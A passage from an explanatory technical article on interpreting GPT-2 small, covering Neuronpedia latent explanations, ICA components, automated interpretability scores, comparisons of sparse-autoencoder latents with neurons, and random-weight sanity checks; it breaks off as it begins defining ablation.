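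Other pages are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 Turbo described latent 22949 in layer 10 as "opinions or thoughts expressed by individuals". On Neuronpedia, the tokens this latent promotes are almost all punctuation, including an opening square bracket and a comma followed by a quotation mark. The latent also suppresses several tokens that end a sentence without a quotation mark, so it may track whether the text is inside a quotation. Quotations often contain opinions, so the explanation could fit the top examples without describing what the latent represents.

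Neuronpedia has contradictory explanations for latent 18262 in layer 8, generated by two different models. The first is words about technology and programming, and the second is verbs and proper nouns "that indicate existence or identity". The second explanation has an average score of 49 out of 100. The ten tokens that the latent promotes most all begin with the letter B, which neither explanation mentions.

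Latent 2532 in layer 10 has an explanation about location or direction, but Neuronpedia lists "these", "them", "him" and "Fukushima" among the tokens it promotes. All four could follow a preposition such as "towards", so the latent might fire on prepositions and help to predict their objects. Testing this guess would require trying prepositions unrelated to place, such as "despite".

These examples show why it is worth comparing the explanation with the promoted tokens, since the explaining model was given only the top activations. They don't show how often explanations fail.

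### What a page cannot show

Even when everything on a page agrees, the page is incomplete, because it shows only the top ten promoted tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. From the top ten alone, latent 89 in layer 8 seems to promote tokens consisting of a space and two capital letters. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* plots the latent's effect on the whole vocabulary and finds that it promotes tokens in capitals generally.

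The post sorts latents by the shape of this plot into prediction, suppression and partition groups, the same types that Gurnee and colleagues used for neurons. Another group promotes closing brackets or quotation marks. The post doesn't count the latents in each group, so the resemblance doesn't show that the types occur in the same proportions among latents as among neurons.

The post looks for latents tied to a particular kind of word by testing whether the tokens in a prepared list rank unusually high in a latent's effects. Latent 5382 stood out for verbs ending in "-ing", and latent 2896 for boys' names. The second result turned out to be misleading. Latent 2896 also promotes titles such as "Mr" and suppresses words associated with women. It often seems to fire on punctuation after "he" or "his", so describing it as a latent for boys' names would be wrong about when it fires.

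Promoted tokens are especially ambiguous in GPT-2 small because the model uses the same vectors for reading and predicting tokens. A direction that represents "the current word is Carol" may resemble the vector for "Carol", and the page would then list "Carol" as a promoted token even if the model does not predict that name next. For example, latent 18206 in layer 8 promotes girls' names but also fires on them. It fires especially strongly on the second half of a name that the tokenizer has split, such as "ole" in "Carole", and doesn't fire on "ole" alone, so it may be assembling a name from its parts instead of predicting one.

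The promoted tokens also don't show a latent's effects through later layers. A latent in layer 11 has only one layer left to influence, but one in layer 2 can affect ten, and its main role might be to activate neurons in layer 5 or affect an attention head. Finding such effects requires changing the latent's activation while the model runs and measuring how the output changes.

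## Directions found by independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method used since the 1980s, finds directions without training a dictionary. In June 2026, Liu and Han published the version used for Neuronpedia's ICA set for GPT-2 small. Their version also works on the larger models Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base.

Liu and Han present ICA as a low-compute first look at a model before training an SAE. Saving compute is a stronger argument for larger models than for GPT-2 small. According to Liu and Han, Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Bloom trained each SAE on GPT-2 small in about three hours.

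### Why the shape of the distribution matters

If a direction responds only to the word "after", the projections onto it are close to zero for nearly every token and large for a few, so their histogram has a narrow peak and a long tail. A random direction mixes many features, so its projections are closer to a bell curve. Directions that respond to few tokens should therefore be recognizable from the shape of their histograms.

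Liu and Han measure this with *excess kurtosis*, kurtosis minus 3, so a bell curve scores 0. A projection that is 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest scores about 95. Mixing features lowers the score quickly. If 768 perpendicular, independent and equally strong features each scored 95, random directions would average about 0.4.

### Centring, whitening and rotation

ICA begins with *centring*, which subtracts the average activation. *Whitening* then rotates and stretches the space so that the projections onto every direction have variance 1. Finally, a *rotation* makes the distribution of projections onto each axis as unlike a bell curve as possible.

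In this invented example, features A and B occur independently and are equally common and equally strong:

| Stage | Feature A | Feature B | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original space | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| Axes turned to the principal components | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.89, −0.45) | 0.6 |
| After whitening | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 |
| After the final rotation | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 |

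*Principal component analysis* (PCA) stops at the second row. Its first direction has the most variance, and each later direction has the most variance among those perpendicular to the earlier ones. Here the first principal component lies halfway between A and B. The projection onto it is 0.89 when either feature is present, so it is polysemantic. Whitening makes A and B perpendicular, and the rotation can then put each on its own axis. B ends up with a minus sign because ICA cannot determine which way along an axis is positive.

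Every direction now has the same variance, so variance can't be used to choose the rotation. FastICA, the algorithm that Liu and Han use, instead computes the average of log cosh(s), where s is the projection. This average is about 0.375 for a bell curve with variance 1. It falls to about 0.09 if the projection is 10 or −10 on one token in a hundred and 0 otherwise, and rises to 0.43 if the projection is always 1 or −1. FastICA adjusts all the axes together, keeping them perpendicular, to move their averages away from the bell curve's value. Kurtosis could also serve as the target, but it depends on fourth powers, so a few extreme tokens could determine the result. For large projections, log cosh(s) grows only in proportion to the size of s.

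Undoing the whitening gives each component a *reading direction*, used to measure the component in an activation, and a *writing direction*, used to add it to one. In the example, the writing directions are those of A and B, and the reading directions are proportional to (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). The first two latents in the earlier SAE example had the same decoder directions and encoder weights, apart from the third coordinate. ICA can recover both features here because there are no more features than dimensions.

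### Making ICA work on GPT-2 small

Standard FastICA often fails to converge on language model activations. With one million activations per layer, it converged in only two of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. This is one reason Liu and Han think an earlier comparison by Cunningham and colleagues underrated it, and they made three changes.

Liu and Han scale every activation to length 1 before centring, so that a few very long activations cannot dominate the whitening. FastICA normally has to run until every component has stopped moving, so a single component that keeps oscillating can cause the whole layer to fail. If a layer fails this test, they still accept it when at least 95% of its components have settled, and they flag the others as unstable. In a layer with 768 components, up to 38 could be unstable.

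| Layers accepted, out of 12 | Every component must settle | 95% is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 2 | 6 |
| Activations scaled to length 1 | 8 | 10 |

For layers that still fail, they retry with half as many components, then a quarter, and so on, down to a minimum of 16. The table does not include these retries.

A fit can settle on the wrong components. With the first two changes in place, nine layers passed on 1,000 activations each, but only five passed on 3,000. A thousand points in 768 dimensions give little information about the shape of a distribution, so some of those fits had probably settled on noise. The downloadable fit on Hugging Face used far more data but ran for only 20 rounds in each layer, compared with an average of 228 in the paper's run on a million activations, so the downloadable components may be less settled.

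Because of the scaling, a neuron's contribution to a component's score is the dot product of the reading direction and the vector the neuron adds, divided by the length of the stream. This holds if that length stays about the same.

### How selective the components are

In GPT-2 small, random directions had an excess kurtosis close to 0, public SAE directions scored higher, and ICA components scored highest. Liu and Han found the same order in Gemma and Qwen. The ICA scores mainly confirm that the search worked. The SAE scores are more informative because SAE training does not aim for high kurtosis. In a random sample of 50 ICA components from GPT-2 small, excess kurtosis ranged from −1.1 to 298, with a median of about 24.

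A component that is active on few tokens may depend on the token alone or on a long passage before it. To distinguish these cases, Liu and Han take about 20 tokens on which a component is strongly active. For each, they run the model on that token alone, then with one preceding token, and so on up to 11 tokens in total. They record the number of tokens needed for the component to be among the 15 strongest again, with its original sign. The average of this number over the examples is the component's *effective receptive field*.

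The "after" component in layer 0 needs one token of text, while a layer 10 component for video-game language needs 3.2 and a layer 9 component for references to a spokesperson needs 5.3. In all three models, most components in early layers need very little text, and later layers have more components that depend on context. The components that need the most text are often most common in the middle layers.

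Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Liu and Han suggest that this is why earlier work found high-kurtosis SAE latents easier to explain, since the top examples show the word or phrase that triggers them. For GPT-2 small, the measure may overstate how much context a component needs, because running the model on a single token puts that token in first position, where activations are unusual. This alone could keep a component out of the top 15.

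### Labelling 50 components

To test whether people can interpret the components, Liu and Han had annotators label 50 randomly chosen stable components from each model. For GPT-2 small, 44 received a high-confidence label, four a medium-confidence label and one a low-confidence label, and one was unclear. With a sample this small, the share of all stable GPT-2 small components that would get a high-confidence label could plausibly be from 76% to 94%.

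Liu and Han describe the annotators only as experts. Each annotator studied a component's top examples, and weaker ones if the pattern was unclear, then wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that should not. Replacing "ran after the ball" with "ran through the ball" changed the "after" component's score from −22.7 to 1.5. The video-game component scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon and 0.2 on a parallel sentence about when to leave before dinner. These differences are very large, since the paper defines the scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

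A second expert used new sentences to test the 127 high-confidence labels from all three models, and judged 121 labels supported and six partly supported. The expert knew the original labels, so the test was not blind.

The annotators did not label any neurons, SAE latents or random directions in the same way, so the audit cannot show that ICA components are easier to interpret than neurons. The lack of random directions also matters because most random directions in BERT seemed meaningful to Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators. Liu and Han's test sentences are a stricter test, but nobody knows how many random directions would pass it.

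The full list of labels suggests that components with low excess kurtosis are harder to interpret. Of the 150 components from the three models, ten had an excess kurtosis below 1.5, and only one of those received a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140. However, high kurtosis does not guarantee a clear meaning. The annotators could not find a reliable interpretation for one Gemma component with an excess kurtosis of 75.

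Most of the GPT-2 small labels are simple. The annotators classified 23 of the 50 components as responding to particular words or symbols, such as "very", "if" or the semicolon, and seven as responding to form, such as the letter B. Two components from different layers have the same label, "Letter Z". Each label describes only scores with the same sign as the component's strongest example, and large scores of the opposite sign may mean something else.

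Several components are usually active at once. Liu and Han followed four uses of "bank" in one paragraph through GPT-2 small. At a "grassy bank" by a river, the top five components in layer 8 included one for water and one for finance. At a later "bank of earth", components for departments and investment were still in the top five in layer 10. The model had not yet processed "of earth", and the sentence had just mentioned a bank with accounts and vaults.

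### Overlap with sparse autoencoders

Liu and Han matched each component to the closest decoder direction in a public SAE for the same layer, using absolute cosine similarity. For the 50 labelled GPT-2 small components, the similarity to the closest direction ranged from 0.10 to 0.75, with a median of 0.44, well above the chance level of about 0.15. This suggests that ICA and SAEs find related directions, but few of the matches are close.

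A latent and a component can behave similarly even when their cosine similarity is moderate. The latent closest to the "after" component had a cosine of 0.44 with it and was the most active latent on the component's top example. The latent closest to the "Water, Removed" component had a cosine of 0.10 with it and was inactive on that component's top example.

The latent in the pair with a cosine of 0.75 is number 29658 in layer 10. Neuronpedia describes it as responding to numbers and symbols in mathematics or programming. Liu and Han consider this too narrow because the latent also fires on repetitive text outside code. They label the matching component "conditional repetition", but this is the only label in the GPT-2 small audit that received low confidence.

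ICA components also tend to stay active over more tokens than SAE latents. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, a layer 6 ICA component for finance responded to "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". SAE latents mostly peaked on one token or a short span of the same sentence, as expected, since SAE training penalises or limits activity.

### Probing and intervention

Liu and Han also ran two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. In *sparse probing*, a simple classifier has to recognise a category, such as world news, using only a few directions, chosen because they best separate it from other categories. The test averages results over eight datasets. In layers 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and did better than PCA and ITDA, a method that builds a dictionary with little training. They report the same pattern for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen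 3.5 2B Base. In layer 12 of Gemma, ICA also beat SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

PCA is the most useful comparison for testing the idea behind ICA. Both methods choose at most one direction per dimension, but PCA chooses by variance and ICA by the shape of the distribution. ICA's better results suggest that shape is the better criterion for choosing directions. The comparison did not include neurons.

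*Targeted probe perturbation* sets the N directions most associated with a category to zero, then measures the effect on the classifiers for that category and for others. Ideally, only the classifier for that category is affected. In all three models, ICA did better than public SAEs when N was small or medium, but SAEs caught up or overtook it when N was large. According to the ICA Lens project's website, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, removing 500 directions uses up a much larger share of ICA's directions because ICA has fewer of them. In GPT-2 small, where the test counts the two sides of a component separately, 500 is about a third of the maximum.

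These are effects on classifiers, not on the text a model writes. Liu and Han also cite a warning that the scores can be sensitive to the benchmark's settings. Under *Future projects*, ICA Lens lists steering a model with ICA components among ideas that researchers still have to test.

### At most 768 components

ICA cannot return more components than the space has dimensions, because its last step rotates a set of perpendicular axes. In GPT-2 small, that limit is 768 components per layer. If the positive and negative sides of every component represented different features, ICA would find 1,536 features per layer, one sixteenth of the number of latents in each of Bloom's SAEs. Any other features would have to share a component or be missed. ICA Lens suggests fitting ICA to different kinds of text and comparing the results, or using variants that allow more components than dimensions.

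A full set of 768 independent components is a change of coordinates, so it can rebuild the scaled activation exactly. Nearly every component has at least a small score on every token, whereas a sparse autoencoder sets most of its features to zero. The few strongest components at a token therefore describe only part of its activation.

Even so, the audit suggests that an analyst can find interpretable directions in the stream without a huge dictionary, and that choosing better axes can help a great deal. This isn't strong evidence against superposition, because many of the labels are for common words, letters and punctuation, which ICA might well find even if thousands of rarer features shared the same 768 dimensions. Labels such as "Arrest, Conviction" and "Dead, Killed" may also cover several features that a larger dictionary would separate.

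## Whether directions are easier to explain than neurons

Researchers have compared directions with neurons in at least five other language models, and in each one the directions were easier to explain on average. The only such comparison on GPT-2 small discussed here was informal and done by one person. Later work with random controls found that a direction can score high on ease of explanation even when it reflects nothing the model learned in training.

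### Scoring an explanation

Hundreds of thousands of units are too many to examine by hand, so most studies use a method that Bills and colleagues introduced for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. A language model is given passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short explanation. A second model, given only the explanation, predicts the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. The *automated interpretability score* is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so a perfect explanation scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

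Take an invented latent with activations of 8, 0, 0, 2 and 0 on the words "red coat and blue hat":

| Explanation | Predicted activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The word "red" | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.97 |
| Colours | 10, 0, 0, 10, 0 | 0.79 |
| Clothing | 0, 10, 0, 0, 10 | −0.53 |

For the first row, the true activations differ from their mean by 6, −2, −2, 0 and −2, and the predictions differ from theirs by 8, −2, −2, −2 and −2. The products of these pairs add up to 60. Dividing by √(48 × 80), the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, gives a correlation of 0.97. The explanation scores well although it doesn't predict the response to "blue". On "blue coat and green hat" it would predict 0 for every word, which leaves the correlation undefined. Bricken and colleagues count such cases as zero.

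The score depends on the choice of passages. Most neurons are rarely very active, so random passages give little to predict. Bills and colleagues also reported a *top-and-random* score, which mixes the most activating passages with random ones. This mix makes the task easier for a unit that is usually at zero. Bricken and colleagues note that the score then mostly tests whether the explanation can tell the unit's largest activations from zero.

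*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) replaced predicting exact activations with two yes-or-no tests that need less compute. In *detection*, a language model is given an explanation and a passage, and predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens. Guessing scores 0.5 on both tests. If the model recognises 60 of 100 activating passages and correctly rejects 92 of 100 others, the score is 152/200 = 0.76.

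Paulo and colleagues compared the scores for 81 explanations with human ratings. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for the older method and 0.59 for detection. The same explanation can get very different scores on different tests. For example, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, because it described the right words but not the contexts in which they activated the latent.

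### The first comparisons

Explanation scores for neurons in GPT-2 XL were generally low and fell with depth, according to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes *Automated Interpretability* (2024). Bills and colleagues searched for directions that were easier to explain. They started with random directions, had GPT-4 explain each one, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched those predicted from the explanation, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

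The procedure optimised these directions for the same score it reported, so a large gap is unsurprising. The experiment shows that explainable directions exist in the layer, but not that they are common or that the model uses them. About 1.5% of neurons did just as well, scoring above 0.718. GPT-2 small's neurons may be easier to explain than GPT-2 XL's, because Bills and colleagues found that their method worked worse on larger models.

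Bills and colleagues warn that even a high-scoring explanation of a neuron describes only a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) proposes a stricter standard for GPT-4's explanations, under which a neuron must be active on all the text that fits the explanation and on no other text. Atkinson and Feucht report that the paper also criticizes many of the best-scoring explanations as extremely vague.

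Cunningham and colleagues compared several kinds of direction in the residual stream of Pythia, using 150 units per method. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each unit from five 64-token passages, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict activations on five other strongly activating passages and five random ones. In early layers, SAE latents scored far higher than stream coordinates, random directions, principal components and ICA components. By layer 4, ICA scored about as well as the SAE, and in the last layer the SAE latents scored only slightly higher than the alternatives. Liu and Han later argued that this comparison underrated ICA.

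Scores varied widely even among the latents. These are the first five in layer 1:

| GPT-4's explanation, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

This comparison used stream coordinates, not MLP neurons. The coordinates scored no better than random directions, as expected in a space without a privileged basis. Cunningham and colleagues also trained SAEs on MLP activations, where they could compare latents with neurons. Many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score. Leaving out the rest could make the dictionary look better than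 it is.

Bricken and colleagues compared latents and neurons in the MLP of a one-layer model, where both describe the same 512 activations. One researcher rated 162 units without knowing which were latents and which were neurons. He looked at examples from eleven evenly spaced activation ranges, to avoid judging units by their strongest activations alone, and rated 412 ranges in total. The team considered a unit quite interpretable if its rating was above 8. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not even form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented.

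Automated tests gave the same ranking. In one, Claude read an explanation of when a unit is active and guessed which tokens the unit promotes. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, while random guessing would give 50%. This test is harder to pass by accident, because the SAE's training did not use the latents' effects on the output.

Some latents had no counterpart among the neurons. One responded to Hebrew text, and its highest correlation with any neuron was only 0.1. A search for neurons with Hebrew in their top examples found none.

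The blind rating is the strongest early evidence, but it comes from one annotator on the research team, who might sometimes have recognised a neuron by its messier activations. The researchers also excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents because they rarely or never fired. The model studied had only 512 neurons, so it may have to pack more features into each one than GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 neurons in each of its twelve layers.

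### An informal test on GPT-2 small

In January 2024, the developer of Neuronpedia compared GPT-2 small's neurons with about 325,000 active latents from OpenAI's December 2023 release. These latents lie in neuron space, which makes them natural to compare with neurons, but the comparison does not show whether residual-stream directions would be easier to explain.

The first test was a search for latents and neurons that respond to the colour red. Entering the word "red" alone led to a layer 0 latent that fired on those letters almost anywhere, including inside "Credentials". Only about 35% of its firings were on the colour. Entering the sentence "My favorite color is red" led to a better latent, number 22004 in layer 1, which responded to "red" as a colour and more weakly to "crimson" when that word replaced "red". The best neuron found responded to colours in general.

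The second test used the 25 latents and the 25 neurons that a passage about the *Odyssey* activated most. A unit counted as a match if the word that activated it in the passage was the same as, or close to, the word that activated it most in other text. All 25 latents matched, compared with four of the neurons.

The difference is large, but the criterion favors units that detect a single word. Of the 25 latents, 22 were in layer 0, where the MLP's input contains little information beyond the token itself. Latents that detect a token are real and easy to explain, but an analyst learns little from them that the text doesn't already show.

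When layer 0 was excluded, 22 of the top 25 latents still matched. Latents did better than neurons in every layer, but their results worsened with depth and were poor in layer 11. The gap was smallest in layers 6 to 9. The criterion may cause part of the decline, since a latent in a later layer that responds to a topic could have a different top word in every text. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found that scores in Gemma 2 9B were lowest in the earliest layers and about level after that.

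The latents also outnumbered the neurons by nearly nine to one, so the search had more chances to find a good match among them. The top 25 neurons are the top 0.07% of all neurons, and the same share of the latents would be about 220. It would have been fairer to check those 220 or to repeat the search on a random sample of 36,864 latents, which is the number of neurons. Such a sample would contain only about three of the original 25 latents. The test also used only one passage, and the person judging the matches knew which units were neurons.

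### Matching the number of units and their sparsity

Paulo and colleagues' comparison addresses several of these problems. They scored randomly chosen units instead of the best search results. For each unit, the test used 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of its range of activations, and 100 passages on which it was inactive. They also made neurons artificially sparse by counting only the 32 or 256 most active ones on each token. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored the explanations. The table gives median scores:

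| Model | Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Neurons, top 32 per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Neurons, top 256 per token | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 262,000 latents, residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 262,000 latents, MLP | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons, top 32 per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
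| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons, top 256 per token | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Explanations assigned to the wrong latent scored 0.51, close to guessing. The neurons of Llama 3.1 8B did only slightly better than that.

The smaller Gemma dictionary is the closest match to the neurons in number and sparsity. Gemma 2 9B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, almost as many as the dictionary has latents. SAEs of this size typically had 30 to 70 latents active on a token, so limiting the neurons to 32 per token makes the sparsity similar. The latents still scored 0.11 higher on each test. Lowering the limit from 256 neurons to 32 raised the neurons' scores in Gemma by 0.02 to 0.03, which closed only a small part of the gap.

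Dictionary size has only a modest effect here too. Increasing the dictionary from 16,000 to 131,000 latents raised Gemma's scores by 0.03 and 0.04. Cunningham and colleagues similarly found that Pythia dictionaries with fewer latents than the stream has dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones. So latents don't seem to need a huge dictionary to be easier to explain than neurons. The smaller dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, though, so using them would leave more of the model unexplained.

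Keeping only the most active neurons is a crude way to make neurons sparse, because the model also uses the weaker activations, and a neuron may carry information in small changes that the cutoff removes. The comparison fairly tests whether sparsity alone produces the latents' scores, but it is less informative about how well people could explain everything a neuron does.

### Bias from the strongest examples

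Looking only at a unit's strongest activations can miss its other meanings, as the study of BERT showed. This bias probably favours neurons over latents, because neurons are more likely to have several meanings. Bricken et al. and Paulo et al. also sampled weaker activations and still found latents easier to explain.

The bias also affects explanations of latents. For one Gemma latent, the top examples led to an explanation about buffers that separate or protect things. Examples from the whole range added words such as "buff" and the name "Buffy". The fuller explanation raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. But a wider sample can also make an explanation worse. Another latent's top examples were clearly about food and leftovers, but a sample from the whole range produced a vague explanation about prepositions and possession. Its fuzzing score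 was 0.57, compared with 0.89 for the explanation about food.

Median fuzzing scores in Gemma were 0.77 when explanations were based on examples from the whole activation range and 0.73 when they were based on top examples only. Many of Neuronpedia's explanations for GPT-2 small come from top activations, so some may be too narrow. One of the OpenAI latents in layer 3 had "love" in all 20 of its stored examples, and GPT-4's explanation reflected that. When Neuronpedia's developer replaced "love" with other words, the latent also fired on "hate", but not on "like".

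EleutherAI, a research organisation, points out that randomly chosen passages on which a latent is inactive are a weak test of an explanation's precision. Suppose a latent responds to "red" only as a colour. Very few random passages contain "red" in any other sense, so the explanation "the word 'red'" would do almost as well as the correct one. EleutherAI proposes using harder passages that activate other latents with similar decoder directions.

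### Models with random weights

If SAEs find what a model has learned, they should do much worse on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of the normal models and of versions with random weights, then scored 100 latents from each SAE with fuzzing. In many settings, especially in the larger models, SAEs from the random and normal versions had similar scores.

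SAE latents from a random transformer can be easy to explain, probably because the transformer still gives each token a consistent vector. An SAE can learn a latent that detects "dog", and a language model can easily explain it, although the transformer has learned nothing about dogs. When Heap and colleagues replaced a token's vector with fresh random noise each time the token appeared, fuzzing scores fell nearly to chance, which confirmed that this consistency matters.

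They also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later latents represent more abstract things. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise. The SAEs had found different kinds of latents in the two cases, but their interpretability scores differed very little.

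Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. The resulting SAE had many latents for single tokens, but the researchers could not interpret most of the others. Heap and colleagues also found a clear gap between the scores of random and trained models at 70 million parameters, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Their study did not include GPT-2, but GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, is near the small end of their range, so its scores may separate random from trained models better than those of large models do.

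These controls are consistent with the finding that latents are easier to explain than neurons, but they cast doubt on the inference that an easily explained latent is a feature the model has learned to use. The doubt is greatest for latents that detect a single token, including those that did so well in the *Odyssey* test. Nearly half the labels in the audit of ICA components were also for particular words or symbols.

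### SAEs with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and put the randomness into the SAE. They worked mainly with layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents, and compared normal SAEs with three restricted versions:

| Version | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
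| Frozen decoder | Decoder directions | Encoder |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Decoder directions stay within a cosine of 0.8 of their random starting points | Encoder, and the decoder within that limit |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder directions | Activation thresholds and decoder |

GPT-4o mini explained 200 latents from each SAE, then used each explanation to predict which of 100 passages activated that latent. With the BatchTopK design, its predictions were 90% accurate for the normal SAE and 88% accurate for the soft-frozen version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the metrics rather than of SAEs.

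A cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning, which makes the soft-frozen result less surprising. A direction with that cosine to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting point. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent could align with a feature about 29 times as closely as a random direction would.

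The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for explanations, since a latent's encoder largely determines when it fires. Training the encoder clearly makes latents easier to explain. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, while the normal SAE's latents had a mean score of 0.90. Paulo and colleagues found a similar gap with an SAE whose weights were all random. Its median fuzzing score was 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained SAE with about the same number of latents.

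A high score is therefore evidence about the encoder but provides little evidence about the decoder direction. This matters for GPT-2 small because researchers usually compare and publish the decoder directions. A latent can fire on legal text even if its decoder direction is a poor estimate of how the model represents law.

In a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents, some will also fit almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well the best single latent could recognise a category, such as a news topic. At an L0 of 225, the SAE with a frozen decoder matched the normal SAE's accuracy of 0.70, and the one with a frozen encoder reached 0.65. A good latent for "law" in GPT-2 small therefore needs to be compared with the best neuron and with the best of as many random directions as there are latents.

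In a further experiment, the researchers generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity was above 0.8. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only three features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common features.

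OpenAI's later directions for GPT-2 small come from TopK SAEs, but the TopK result may not carry over to them. Real features are not independent, as the artificial ones were, and nobody can choose the right number of latents for them in advance. The artificial data was harder in one respect, because its features interfered with each other more. With 20 random features active in 100 dimensions, the typical interference is √20 × 0.1 = 0.45. With 65 active in 768 dimensions, as in Bloom's layer 8 SAE, it would be √65 × 0.036 = 0.29.

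### Latents that miss similar text

An explanation such as "text about law" suggests that a latent fires on all such text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 activating examples, but no explanation, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

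One study examined an SAE with about a million latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was only 0.24.

Human raters judged 62 of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent, mixed with real activating examples and unrelated texts. They rated 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real activating examples as indistinguishable from the latent's known examples, so the new texts themselves were not the problem.

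One known cause is *feature absorption*. If an SAE has latents for both mathematics and algebra, training for sparsity can stop the mathematics latent from activating on algebra, because the algebra latent already covers it. The mathematics latent then has an exception that its explanation leaves out. Across seven SAE designs, average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, so a wider SAE can give clearer explanations but less reliable detectors.

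These figures may make the SAE as a whole look better than it is. Tian and colleagues could use only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled, because they excluded those that fired rarely or stopped firing when they shortened the examples. They did not test neurons. A neuron that fires on legal text and many other kinds of text might miss fewer legal texts than a narrow latent does, but be a worse guide to whether a text is about law.

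### The missing comparison on GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small's latents are probably easier to explain than its neurons on average. The same result appeared in a one-layer model and in models far larger than GPT-2 small, with both human and automated judges. It also held in Gemma when latents and neurons were roughly matched in number and sparsity. But the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in a GPT-2 small replica were usually interpretable, and some easily explained latents, such as one that only detects a comma, may hardly be worth explaining.

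None of these studies compares GPT-2 small's neurons with its residual-stream directions under the same conditions. OpenAI explained neurons and Neuronpedia explained latents using different examples and methods, so their explanations can't provide that comparison. A proper test would draw equal numbers of neurons and latents at random from the same part of the model, match how often they are active, and use examples from the whole range of activation. The judges would not know which units were neurons and which were latents. Random directions and a copy of GPT-2 small with shuffled weights would serve as controls, and newly written texts would test whether each unit fires where its explanation predicts.

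The comparison would need to account for location, because a neuron takes its input from the stream between attention and the MLP, while most published residual-stream directions describe the stream before or after a whole layer. OpenAI's directions in the space of neuron activations avoid this problem and would make a good first test. They would not settle whether residual-stream directions are easier to explain than neurons in GPT-2 small, since the evidence for that still comes mainly from other models.

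## Whether changing a direction changes what the model does

A direction can be easy to explain and still have almost no effect on the model's predictions. Suppose that legal text always adds equal amounts of two perpendicular directions, p and q, to the residual stream, and that later layers read p but not q. The projection onto q would identify legal text perfectly, but changing it would affect the output only slightly, through LayerNorm. An SAE might well learn q, or a mixture of p and q, because ordinary SAE training rewards reconstructing the stream whether or not later layers use what is reconstructed. The direct way to tell p from q is to change each one while the model runs and compare the effects on the output.

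### Ablating, adding and replacing

Researchers change a direction in three main ways. With x for the stream vector, d for a direction of length 1 and x · d for the projection, the formulas are:

ablation: x′ = x − (x · d) d

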